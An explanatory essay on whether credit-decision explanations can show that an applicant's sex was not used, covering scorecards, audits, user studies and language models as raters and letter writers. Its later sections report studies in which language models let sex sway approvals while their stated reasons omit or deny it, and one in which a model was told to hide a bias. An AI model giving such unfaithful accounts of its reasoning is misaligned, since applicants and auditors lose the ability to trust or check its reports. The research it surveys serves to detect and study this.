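These figures do not show that the models treated women and men differently. The matching used features such as the loan's size and duration and the applicant's age, but not employment, housing or other instalment plans. Suppose it paired Anna with a man who has debts and a home but no steady job. Both score 30 points on the blind scorecard and are refused. Compared with the average applicant, Anna gains 6 points for employment and loses 15 for housing, while he loses 24 for employment and gains 15 for housing. Their explanations differ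 even though the scorecard does not use sex.

The paper's simulation supports this doubt. The true outcomes depended only on financial features unrelated to group membership, and an ordinary model predicted them almost perfectly. Yet the test reported different reasons for 39 per cent of people. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people can affect the result. They also link the German findings to lending in the 1990s, but the loans were made about twenty years earlier.

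A cleaner test would compare the explanations for two records that differ only in sex. Like the flip test, it could detect a model that applies different rules to women and men, but it could not detect proxies for sex.

### The case for leaving sex out

The evidence against excluding sex does not mean that lenders should use it freely. Exclusion is simple, and anyone with access to an automated system can check it. Gillis and Spiess point out that this is an advantage over loan officers who meet applicants, because nobody can prove that an officer disregarded an applicant's sex. In the first example, exclusion also reduced men's lead from 18 points to 3.6, without anyone having to decide which differences between women and men were fair.

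A clear ban on using sex also makes it harder to disguise discrimination as correction. The law professor Andrew Selbst, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), warned that allowing gender as an input would let bad actors discriminate in ways that are "very hard to police". He also worried that this could harm non-binary and trans people. If sex were allowed, a regulator would have to judge whether each use of it made a model more accurate or only favoured one group, which is much harder than checking that sex is absent.

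The most direct objection to correcting the pricing error is that the correction uses sex. The model that removed the error in Coots and colleagues' data would give a woman and a man with the same finances different risk estimates, which is disparate treatment under American law. Men who repay reliably could reasonably complain that they were paying more because other men did not repay reliably.

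Kelley and colleagues also tried predicting each applicant's gender and using the prediction instead of the applicant's actual gender. This reduced discrimination by almost 70 per cent in their simulation, according to INSEAD Knowledge. An American lender that did this would be deliberately using a proxy for sex, and the method would not help a woman whose record resembled a typical man's.

Rebalancing the training data uses sex only before the model scores anyone. In the example about work experience, adding more women to the data could lead the model to accept everyone with three years of experience. Creditworthy women would then get loans, but so would men whom the lender considers too risky. Averaging sex out also avoids treating applicants differently by sex. However, both methods need records of past borrowers' sex, which American lenders are generally not allowed to collect except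 for mortgages.

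## Can an applicant or an auditor tell whether an explanation is true?

Anna has a letter giving the reasons for her refusal, and she knows her own job, debts and housing. She can use these to check whether the lender has her facts right, but she can't check whether it has described its scorecard correctly, because she never sees the scorecard.

### What one refusal reveals

Suppose the lender tells Anna more than US law requires. It writes that the pass mark is 60, that her steady job earned 30 points, and that her debts and lack of a home earned none. If she guesses that the scorecard has the form

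aE + bD + cH + dM

then she knows that a is 30. But D, H and M are all 0 for her, so b, c and d could be anything. The bonus for being a man could be 0, 15 or 500 points, and her letter would be the same.

Counterfactuals narrow the range. If the lender truthfully adds that she would have got the loan without her other debts, b must be at least 30, as it is on both scorecards. If it also truthfully says that owning a home would have been enough, c must be at least 30, which rules out the sex-using scorecard. But other scorecards that use sex remain possible, such as 30E + 40D + 30H + 20M. It gives every woman the same score as the blind scorecard does, so the lender could truthfully tell Anna the same things about her points, or about changing her job, debts or housing, under either one. Yet under this third scorecard, a man whose only advantage is having no debts scores 60 and gets a loan,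 while a woman with the same record scores 40 and does not.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several incompatible theories. It also affects honest lenders when they build a model, because equally accurate models can have different explanations. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) illustrates this with 10,000 simulated credit scores.

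Even a complete formula would not let Anna tell whether her explanation is true. If the lender used the scorecard that includes sex but sent her the blind one, she would add up 30 points, short of the 60 needed for approval, and find nothing wrong. Bea would catch the lie, because she scores 60 on the blind scorecard but the lender refused her.

Whether an explanation is true also depends on what it is meant to claim. For example, on the scorecard that uses sex, "debts and no home" is a sufficient reason for Anna's refusal but doesn't account for all the points she missed. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves. Shanklin and colleagues point out that existing tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same explanation. The tests differ in which claim they check, which comparisons they use to check it and how they combine the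 results. An auditor who wants to know whether sex played a causal role therefore has to get the lender to make a claim about sex before testing the explanation.

### Explanations from an interested party

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two situations in which people ask for explanations. Engineers debugging their own model all want an accurate explanation of how it works. But a bank that has refused a loan has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to contest, because the customer may use it to challenge the refusal.

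They argue that explanation methods designed for the first situation fail in the second. A complex model has no single correct explanation of an individual decision, so the bank can choose among several. It can pick the comparison group, the counterfactual, or the order in which its software tries to drop facts from a reason, and each choice can remove sex from the explanation without making any statement false. A provider can also make an explanation actively misleading in ways its recipient cannot detect.

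They think testing explanations helps little. An examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision, and anyone able to do more could test the decisions directly and ignore the explanation. This is mostly right when the question is whether sex affected the decision. An auditor who could submit Bea's record once as a woman's and once as a man's would hardly need the lender's reasons. But reasons can help an auditor decide what to submit. If Anna's letter mentions housing, the auditor's obvious next step is to submit a record like hers but with a home.

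Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society will not allow lenders this discretion, it has to forbid black-box models and require readable ones. But the imaginary lender's scorecards are about as readable as a model can be, and Anna still cannot check her letter. A simple model protects applicants only if an outsider can see it and confirm that the lender uses it.

### How many decisions would an outside auditor need?

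Refused applicants could pool their letters, or an auditor could collect them. Suppose the lender uses the scorecard that includes sex but tells everyone it uses the blind one. Its decisions contradict this claim only for women who own a home and have exactly one of the other two advantages. If half the applicants are women, and the earlier rates of employment, debt and home ownership apply, these women make up 8.8 per cent of applicants. An auditor who collected the records and decisions of 50 randomly chosen applicants would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of these women.

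This audit is easy because the lender's false explanation covers every applicant. Explanations of complex models are usually local, meaning they describe the model only for applicants who resemble the one whose decision is being explained. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much data an auditor needs to check local explanations.

The auditor sees a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation for each, but cannot run the model. Each explanation consists of a region, which is a group of similar applicants, and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions within that region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations whose rules get too many of those decisions wrong.

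To check an explanation this way, the auditor needs other applicants from the explanation's region. The number of applicants needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of applicants that any explanation covers. With fewer, any method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some models and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method whose data requirement grows at about the same rate, so an audit is feasible when the regions are large.

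The region an explanation covers can be extremely small. In one constructed example, an explanation that uses a linear rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers a share of applicants no larger than 3^(1 − d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, the number in the German Credit data, that share is about one in 1.16 billion. No lender has enough applicants for anyone to check an explanation that narrow against a second person.

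They designed that example to be difficult, with data lying on three nested spheres, and loan files may not look like that. They accept that rule-based explanations can be checked on tables with few features. Their results do not cover Shapley values, which do not specify a region or a rule, so it is unclear to an applicant which other people's decisions, if any, would count against a Shapley explanation.

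An audit can confirm that an explanation is true without revealing that the scorecard uses sex. About 20 per cent of the imaginary lender's applicants have debts and no home, and the sex-using scorecard refuses all of them. An auditor could quickly establish that "debts and no home" is enough for a refusal, and would learn nothing about the 15 points the scorecard gives for being a man. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider passing their test necessary but not sufficient for trust. For complex models, they see no way forward except an auditor with more access to the model than a group of customers could ever have.

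### Evidence that a refusal was mistaken

An applicant may care less about whether the explanation is true than about whether it helps her overturn the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking advice. An applicant who wants advice accepts the refusal and asks what to change, whereas one who contests it believes that the lender misjudged her.

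They define two ways a refusal can be mistaken. The applicant might have gone on to repay the loan, which nobody can know when she applies. Or her true chance of repaying, given her features, might be above the lender's threshold, so a perfect model would have accepted her.

They then examine three popular kinds of explanation, each combined with a common-sense rule that the applicant might use to spot a mistake:

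| Explanation | What it provides | Common-sense rule |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A similar record that gets the opposite decision | Very similar people should get the same decision |
| LIME | A simple linear model fitted to the scores of similar records | A better record should not lower the chance of a loan |
| Anchors | A set of facts that nearly always fixes the decision for similar records | Certain facts should be enough for a loan |

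Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the rule is correct, a conflict between it and the explanation shows at most that the model is wrong about somebody similar to the applicant. Suppose Anna learns that owning a home would not have got her the loan, and she is right that people with a steady job and a home deserve a loan. She has found a mistake about people like Bea, but refusing Anna may still be justified, because she has no home.

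In their view, three other kinds of evidence do support reversing the decision. The lender may have used wrong facts about the applicant. She may have relevant evidence that the lender never considered, such as a long record of paying rent on time. Or other models just as good as the lender's may give her a different result.

The last of these comes with a theorem. Suppose the lender's method of building models could equally well have produced any of 100 models, of which 70 would refuse Anna and 30 would accept her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models give the wrong one, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of giving the wrong decision. This does not mean that her refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because if she should be refused, the wrong models are the 30 that would accept her. She would still have good reason to ask why the lender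 let an arbitrary choice among models decide her case.

All this concerns mistakes about repayment, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set discrimination aside. If the scorecard that uses sex predicted repayment accurately, refusing Bea would be correct by their definition but still illegal.

### What people conclude from explanations

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, published an experiment on whether explanations help people spot bad credit decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults the same five imaginary applications. For each one, participants read the applicant's profile, the algorithm's decision and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

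Two of the decisions were right. In a third, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In a fourth, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of past debt collection accounts. In a fifth, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. The second listed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

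| | All available data | Features used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

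The first column shows the percentage of participants who judged the decision correctly or, in the last row, felt confident. The other columns show differences from the first column in percentage points. People who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning became more confident but worse at noticing that the reasoning was bad. Belton and colleagues suggest that they may have checked whether the algorithm followed its rule rather than whether the rule made sense, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

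The experiment counted a decision as wrong if it differed from the researchers' prediction of who would miss a payment, but real lenders may have other reasons to refuse someone. Almost everyone already accepted the correct refusal, so the experiment could show little about whether fuller explanations prevent unjustified challenges. Still, the sample was large and accuracy fell substantially. None of the errors involved sex, but participants found flaws in the rule harder to spot than flaws in the data, and a penalty for women is a flaw in the rule.

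In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) tested whether people react to the use of gender itself. The 800 participants, drawn from a consumer panel in June 2020, imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. They were given the record of a woman in the German Credit data whom the model would have accepted if she had been listed as a man. In half the scenarios, the model used gender and participants saw it among the inputs; in the rest, gender was absent. Participants received a table of points, a chart of Shapley values, two counterfactuals or no explanation.

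| Explanation | Fairness rating, gender used | Fairness rating, gender absent | Negative comments, gender used | Negative comments, gender absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | 3.4 | 3.7 | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley chart | 3.3 | 3.7 | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactuals | 3.5 | 3.5 | 38% | 39% |

Only the Shapley chart significantly lowered people's ratings of fairness and trust when the model used gender. The counterfactuals made no difference, which is unsurprising because their wording was the same whether or not the model used gender. They told people only how to change the amount or length of the loan. Among participants whose model used gender, 55 per cent of those who got no explanation commented negatively, compared with 38 per cent of those who got counterfactuals. John-Mathews warns that if companies choose the explanations that cause the fewest complaints, they will end up with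 ones that hide discrimination, even if nobody intends it.

The result for the points table is harder to interpret. In the version with gender, the applicant's printed points add up to 243, well above the pass mark of 210, although the accompanying text gave the total as 201. Being a man would have added only two points. Participants who added up the points therefore had a good reason, unrelated to gender, to complain.

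A lender that discriminates through a proxy would not list gender in its explanation. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared direct discrimination with discrimination through a proxy. In the study, 350 people predicted, with a model's help, whether borrowers would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented each borrower's gender and university and trained the models to favour men. Some participants saw the borrower's gender, while others saw the university, which for some women was a women's college.

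Bar charts of each feature's influence helped people recognise the model's unfairness when the charts included gender, but not when they included only the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts predicted repayment for fewer women than did people who saw only the model's prediction. One participant wrote that a graduate of a women's college "didn't go to a good college", apparently taking the model's penalty as evidence about the college.

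Goyal and colleagues then told some participants that the model favoured men, and told them which colleges were mostly female. Those who also had the charts became more likely to call the model unfair and approved more women. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had received neither charts nor disclosures. The participants were in a loan officer's position, but an applicant has the same difficulty with proxies. If Anna's letter gives "no home" as a reason, she cannot tell from it that men in her town own homes more often than women.

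*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested explanation charts for biased models on 818 people without expertise in machine learning. People who understood the charts better saw more bias and trusted the models less. But changing only the design of a chart could also make people see less bias in an equally unfair model, and so trust it more. This effect was small, less than half that of making the model fairer.

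*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021), an early pilot study with 58 participants, found that refusals seemed fairer and more trustworthy when people were given more information. Most participants considered gender the least appropriate feature in the model, yet one found the ranking of features acceptable because gender came last. Bea's case shows that a feature can rank low and still decide the outcome.

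### Where explanations do help

Explanations are most useful for correcting facts. In the FCA experiment, more than nine in ten participants noticed the error, a debt collection account that did not exist, whichever explanation they had. Seeing the data the algorithm had used was what helped them. Counterfactuals are less reliable for this, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls them an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. If the lender's file wrongly recorded that Anna had no home, "you would have got the loan without your other debts" would not alert her to the mistake.

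Reasons can also help people get a loan later. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites user studies in which short lists of reasons helped people reverse a refusal as often as counterfactuals did. Each of those refusals had a single cause. When a refusal has several independent causes, fixing one doesn't reverse it, so Anna would still be refused if she bought a home and reapplied to a lender using the scorecard that includes sex.

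An explanation can also give an applicant grounds for an appeal, if she has a right to appeal. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, European data protection law arguably already entitles people to see the data used about them, try out alternative values and submit further evidence. The EU's revised consumer credit directive is more explicit. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), it lets consumers ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Its provisions apply from 20 November 2026.

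Finally, an explanation commits the lender to a claim that the applicant may be able to test. Suppose the lender writes to Anna that she would have got the loan if she had owned a home, and she then proves that she did own one when she applied. The correction raises her score to 60 on the blind scorecard, which gets her the loan, but only to 45 on the scorecard that uses sex. If the lender refuses her again, she can show that its first letter was false without seeing the scorecard. She still could not prove that the missing points had anything to do with her sex, but the lender would have to explain the contradiction.

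A statement that covers more people commits the lender to more. "We considered several factors in your case" is compatible with any decision about any applicant. But "Nobody's score depends on their sex" covers every applicant, so a single pair of records that differ only in sex but have different scores could refute it.

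## Can a language model's stated reasons show that it ignored sex?

A lender could ask a language model, a program that generates text in reply to written instructions, to rate Anna's application and explain the rating. Or it could keep its scorecard and use a language model only to turn the attributions into a readable letter. Anna might read in either explanation that her sex played no role. A language model that rates applications can itself treat women and men differently. If it only writes the letter, it describes a refusal that has already happened.

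### Language models as credit raters

Researchers can't look up how many points a language model gives for being a man, as they could with a scorecard, so they run paired tests, which apply the flip test to written applications. They submit applications that differ only in a stated attribute and compare the answers. They often repeat each request because a model's answer to the same question can vary.

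In October 2026, *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 18 models from 12 groups of developers. The credit prompt told the model to act as a bank's credit evaluator and rate an application for a $10,000 loan on a scale from 0 to 100. Every applicant had held a full-time job for three years, earned $50,000, paid $500 a month on existing debts, and had a credit score of 680 and $5,000 in savings. Only five facts varied: sex, race (Black or White), age (young or old), citizenship (Western or non-Western) and whether the applicant had a degree. Each model rated each of the 32 possible applicants ten times. Similar prompts for a job and a rented flat brought the total to 17,280 ratings.

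| Average change in rating | Credit | Hiring | Rental housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +0.53 | +0.37 | +0.72 |
| Black rather than White | +0.94 | +1.14 | +1.62 |
| Degree rather than none | +1.54 | +2.13 | +1.22 |
| Models that rated women higher | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The average credit rating was 77, and the effect of sex had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.81 points. Of the 18 models, 10 individually rated women significantly higher. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect is small, and half a point changes a decision only for an applicant within half a point of the pass mark. Chupilkin used only one financial record, so the study can't show whether sex matters more when an applicant's finances are weaker, as Anna's are.

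### Do other tests agree?

*When the Top Answer Decides*, also from October 2026, supports the same conclusion. Five of the six models it tested gave women a significantly higher probability of a favourable answer in decisions about people. Swapping a man for a woman changed between 34 and 110 of 3,150 answers, or 1 to 3.5 per cent.

Earlier results on loans are more mixed. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that some models consistently favoured male loan applicants. In *MASCA* (2025), a credit assessment system made up of several language models, switching applicants from male to female changed 14 of 115 outcomes. Correct outcomes fell from 75 to 67, so 11 changes turned a right answer into a wrong one and three did the opposite.

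*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a study of hiring, found that changing demographic details altered shortlists about as much as running the same request again. Nobody can tell how many of the 14 changes here were due to sex until someone runs the same 115 applications twice without changing anything.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report the most careful contrary result. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and signalled race and sex only through names. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

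This conflicts less with Chupilkin's result than it seems. For loan ratings, the smallest gap between Black and White names that Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect was 0.042 points on a scale from 1 to 5. On the same scale, Chupilkin's gap between women and men in credit is about 0.02 points. Comparing the sexes puts more applications in each group, which lowers the detection limit somewhat, but Vohra and Ravikiran could still have missed an effect that small.

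The direction of the effect can also depend on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, yet some of the models recommended paying the women about 89 cents for every dollar paid to the men. A test of loan approvals could likewise miss a difference in credit limits, which the Apple Card customers complained about.

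Like any flip test, paired tests can't detect proxies or an effect of sex through housing. They can also be too obvious, since real applications don't come in sets that are identical except for the name. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four such applications, the models gave all four the same rank every time, and in 89 per cent of cases described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence of how the models treat race or sex in particular.

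### Why the reasons can leave sex out

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, basing each piece on all the text before it. If it gives the decision first, the reasons that follow may only justify that decision. If it reasons first, the word "woman" in the application can affect which facts the reasoning emphasises, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from university admissions. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same application under the names Christopher and Christina Taylor, with matching pronouns. It rejected Christopher, calling his test score a "significant hurdle". It admitted Christina, praising her "truly impressive" entrepreneurial spirit and suggesting that the score might not reflect her ability. It didn't mention sex in either explanation, and the facts it discussed were in both versions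 of the application.

The same thing could happen to Bea. A language model might refuse her because of her debts and accept a man with the same record because his steady job and home outweigh his debts. Each letter would sound reasonable on its own. Someone would have to compare the two to see that the model had weighed the same debts differently, and the model would not have the man's letter as input when it wrote Bea's.

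### How often does sex change the answer without a mention?

Arcuschin and colleagues used 2,500 synthetic loan applications to test whether language models mention the attributes that influence their decisions. They asked seven models to reason in writing and then approve or reject each application. Other language models proposed attributes that might matter, wrote two versions of each application for every attribute, and checked whether the reasoning cited the attribute as a reason for the decision. The researchers classed an influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the responses where the decision differed between the two versions.

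By this standard, sex had an unmentioned influence in five of the seven models. All five approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. A sixth model did not count because its reasoning mentioned sex too often.

Even a remark that sex was "not a factor" counted as a mention, so the list would also omit a model that used sex but regularly denied doing so. In loan decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographic details only to dismiss them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

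The figures of 1.5 to 2.8 points are differences between approval rates, not the share of applicants whose result changed. Across all the attributes tested, decisions flipped in 5 to 20 per cent of pairs, some in each direction. If 10 of every 100 pairs flipped, six in the woman's favour and four in the man's, women's approval rate would be two points higher. But some of those ten flips may be chance variation that would also occur between two identical applications. In those cases sex didn't affect the decision, so it is accurate to leave it out of the reasons. The study is good evidence that sex influenced approvals while the reasons seldom mentioned it, but it can't show which applicants were affected.

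Arcuschin and colleagues also tested whether their method could find hidden influences by instructing a model to favour certain applicants and not mention this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 cases.

Asking a model directly whether sex mattered is no more reliable. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, gave seven models dilemmas in which a man and a woman proposed different courses of action, then swapped their sexes. The swap changed 6 to 10 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. Each model also had to label the influence of gender on its choice. For two models, every changed pair included at least one "No Influence" label. For two others, only 5 to 7 per cent of changed pairs did, because these models usually chose "Indirect Influence". That label is informative only if a model chooses it less often when swapping the sexes doesn't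 change its decision.

The tone of the reasons may not reveal different treatment either. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of matched résumés, models estimated salaries 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male version, but the sentiment of their written rationales hardly differed between men and women.

### When the reasons do mention it

A model's stated reasons can also be misleading when they mention sex. *FinTrust* (2025), a set of tests for language models in finance, includes a case in which the model Qwen3 predicted that a loan applicant would default, then predicted that he would not after the researchers changed a sensitive attribute. Its reasoning included the words "male, single", but listed being single as a possible "slight negative", which cannot explain why the prediction improved.

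Models' explanations of how they use ordinary features are also unreliable. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested models on financial datasets, including one on loans. The models' accounts of whether a feature raised or lowered their predictions matched the measured attributions only slightly more than half the time, which is little better than guessing.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict the first model's answer to a similar case. It helped for all 18 models tested, removing 11 to 37 per cent of the prediction errors. In a task about people's incomes, explanations were no more likely to be badly misleading when the person's sex differed in the similar case.

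Even so, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

An auditor can therefore treat a model's stated reasons, including a claim that sex was irrelevant, as predictions to test.

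Comparing the reasons for paired applications can also reveal a difference that does not appear in the decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused and gave each to four small models twice. The first version kept the original neighbourhood, which had many minority residents, and the second replaced it with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income.

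Mistral-7B refused the original and White-neighbourhood versions of applications at nearly the same rate. But when it refused both versions of an application from a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave the uninformative reason "other" for 51 per cent of the original versions and only 8 per cent of the White-neighbourhood versions. Another model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in several states, although none of the applications contained credit history.

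Agarwal and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics. This cut one model's gap in refusal rates from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but raised another's from 4.1 to 4.6. The models were small, and the researchers did not use the prompt format most of them had been trained on, so larger models might follow such an instruction better. Still, a lender's instruction to ignore sex is not enough to show that the model did so.

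### Turning attributions into a letter

A language model that only puts an explanation into words has an easier task, provided it receives the attributions. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) found that without the attributions, language models' rankings of the important features only partly matched those of the credit model they were meant to explain. The language models picked plausible reasons for a refusal, which might not be the actual ones.

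Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens studied such letters in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026). They trained a prediction model on each of four datasets, covering German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students, without protected attributes such as sex, age and race. Five language models then wrote explanations for 100 people in each dataset who got an unfavourable prediction, using each person's profile and the three features with the largest Shapley attributions.

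On average, an explanation mentioned only 1.1 to 6.8 per cent of the protected attributes in the profile, depending on the language model. Outside the student data, 45 of the 46 mentions were disclaimers, such as "your gender and race played no role in this decision".

These disclaimers were true in the sense that the attributes were not inputs to the prediction model. But the language models got this information from the prompt and had no access to the prediction model. If Anna's lender used the scorecard that gives men extra points but wrote in the prompt that it ignored sex, her letter could contain the same disclaimer. The disclaimer restates the lender's claim, and even when true, it means only that sex was not an input.

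Some explanations for the student data contain the opposite error. They describe poor health as something that could affect the students' performance and had counted against them, even though, according to the prompt, the prediction model did not use health. So a letter can present a protected attribute as a reason even when the prediction model never received it.

### Different explanations for different groups

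On the law data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a disclaimer that race didn't matter for 38 per cent of non-white applicants and 12 per cent of white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their share to 10 per cent, so the label caused most of the difference. Explanations with a disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features, because the disclaimer used up part of the 250-word limit.

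GPT-4.1 also wrote less positively to boys than to girls in the student data. Relabelling girls as boys made its explanations to them only as positive as those to boys.

Errors of fact came instead from GPT-4o mini's tendency to treat short work experience as counting against an employee, although in the Saudi data one to five years counted in the employee's favour. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the model could make this mistake more often about women even without information about anyone's sex. As a result, it gave the correct direction for the most important feature's effect for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men.

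Withholding the protected attributes from the language models therefore removed most differences in content and tone, but not the errors that came from other features. It made some errors more common in one model.

| Result | Attributes disclosed | Attributes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Features outside the top three mentioned to non-white law applicants (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Feature values stated correctly to Saudi women (GPT-4o mini) | 95.6% | 84.2% |
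| Feature values stated correctly to Saudi employees aged 21 to 30 (GPT-4o mini) | 94.8% | 81.5% |

When the attributes were hidden, GPT-4o mini more often replaced an employee's real details with ones that seemed to justify the decision. For example, it wrote to employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few. The two most accurate language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups.

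The German loans show that an explanation can match the attributions and still be false. Van den Bulck and colleagues report that having no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history all counted in applicants' favour. GPT-4o mini's explanations never matched these attributions, while those of the best models usually did. These odd findings come from the dataset's faulty code table. In the corrected version, the same codes stand for a healthy checking account, large savings and past loans repaid on time. The most faithful models therefore produced false explanations, such as that having no checking account had helped an applicant who in fact had a healthy one.

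### Checking the letter

Some errors are easy to catch automatically. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined a letter-like explanation that a small language model wrote about a person who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The credit model estimated a 94 per cent chance of default, mainly because of the size of the loan. The explanation omitted the loan's size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a business venture, all of which had slightly lowered the predicted risk. Age was not among the main factors supplied to the language model, and it is a protected attribute in the United States.

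This is a single case, so it gives no error rate. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks that would have caught it: the letter must name only features that were supplied, give the right direction for each, and include the most important one. If a letter fails, the lender can send a standard template instead.

These checks compare the letter with the attributions, not with the scorecard. If the lender had calculated an attribution of zero for Anna's sex by comparing her only with other women, a letter that left out her sex would pass all three checks.

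## What evidence would support the claim that sex was not used?

Since a letter can contain a false claim about the scorecard, evidence about whether sex was used has to come from the model, the data behind it, applicants' records and, for some claims, research on life outside the bank. "Sex was not used" can mean four things, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another.

### Sex was not an input

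The lender can first provide the list of features its scorecard receives. The list shows which features the program is supposed to use, but the program may use others. An auditor can check by deleting the sex column from a copy of the lender's data, rerunning the program and confirming that every past score stays the same.

This detects a program that reads the sex column, but not one that reads a field derived from it. Suppose the lender doesn't know whether some applicants own homes, and fills each gap with the most common answer for the applicant's sex. If 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women own homes, the lender records every man with a missing answer as a homeowner and every woman with a missing answer as a tenant. The feature list still contains only employment, debts and housing, but those men get 30 points for home ownership because they are men. Deleting the sex column after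 the lender has filled the gaps doesn't change anyone's score.

To find such fields, the auditor needs the data lineage, a record of where each feature came from and how the lender changed it. The auditor should look especially closely at first names, titles such as "Mrs", and combined fields like the German dataset's "personal status and sex". If the lender buys a score from a credit bureau, the record should include the bureau's lineage too. It should also cover the outcomes that the model learned from. The scorecard fitted to old scores without the sex column gave 18 points for a home instead of 15, because the old scores included extra points for men.

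Only the lender and its suppliers hold these records, so Anna would depend on a regulator or auditor to examine them. The lender should also state whether sex was used to set the weights, even if it removed sex from the data before scoring anyone. This evidence would not settle whether housing is a proxy for sex, or whether an officer who saw Anna's name overruled the score.

### Changing the recorded sex would change no output

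An auditor can run the flip test on a sample of applicants. If the decision changes for none of 1,000 randomly chosen records, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it would change for fewer than 0.3 per cent of all records. For a lender with 200,000 applicants a year, that could still be almost 600 people. Comparing scores instead of decisions makes the test more sensitive. On the scorecard that uses sex, Anna's score changes even though the decision doesn't, so testing one applicant is enough to show that the scorecard uses sex. If a complex model uses sex only for a rare combination of features, the test could still miss it.

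A proof covers every possible record. For the blind scorecard it takes one line. Take any values of E, D and H, and subtract the woman's score from the man's:

(30E + 40D + 30H) − (30E + 40D + 30H) = 0

The scores are equal, so the decisions are equal whatever the pass mark. On the scorecard that uses sex, the same subtraction gives 15.

For models too complicated to subtract by hand, an auditor can use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. For the sex-using scorecard, the conditions for a woman's refusal and a matching man's approval are:

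- 30E + 40D + 15H < 60
- 30E + 40D + 15H + 15 ≥ 60

A solver might return E = 1, D = 0, H = 1, which is Bea's record. For the blind scorecard, the two conditions would require the same total to be both below 60 and at least 60, so the solver would find no solution. That result would be a proof, because the solver rules out every record instead of sampling some.

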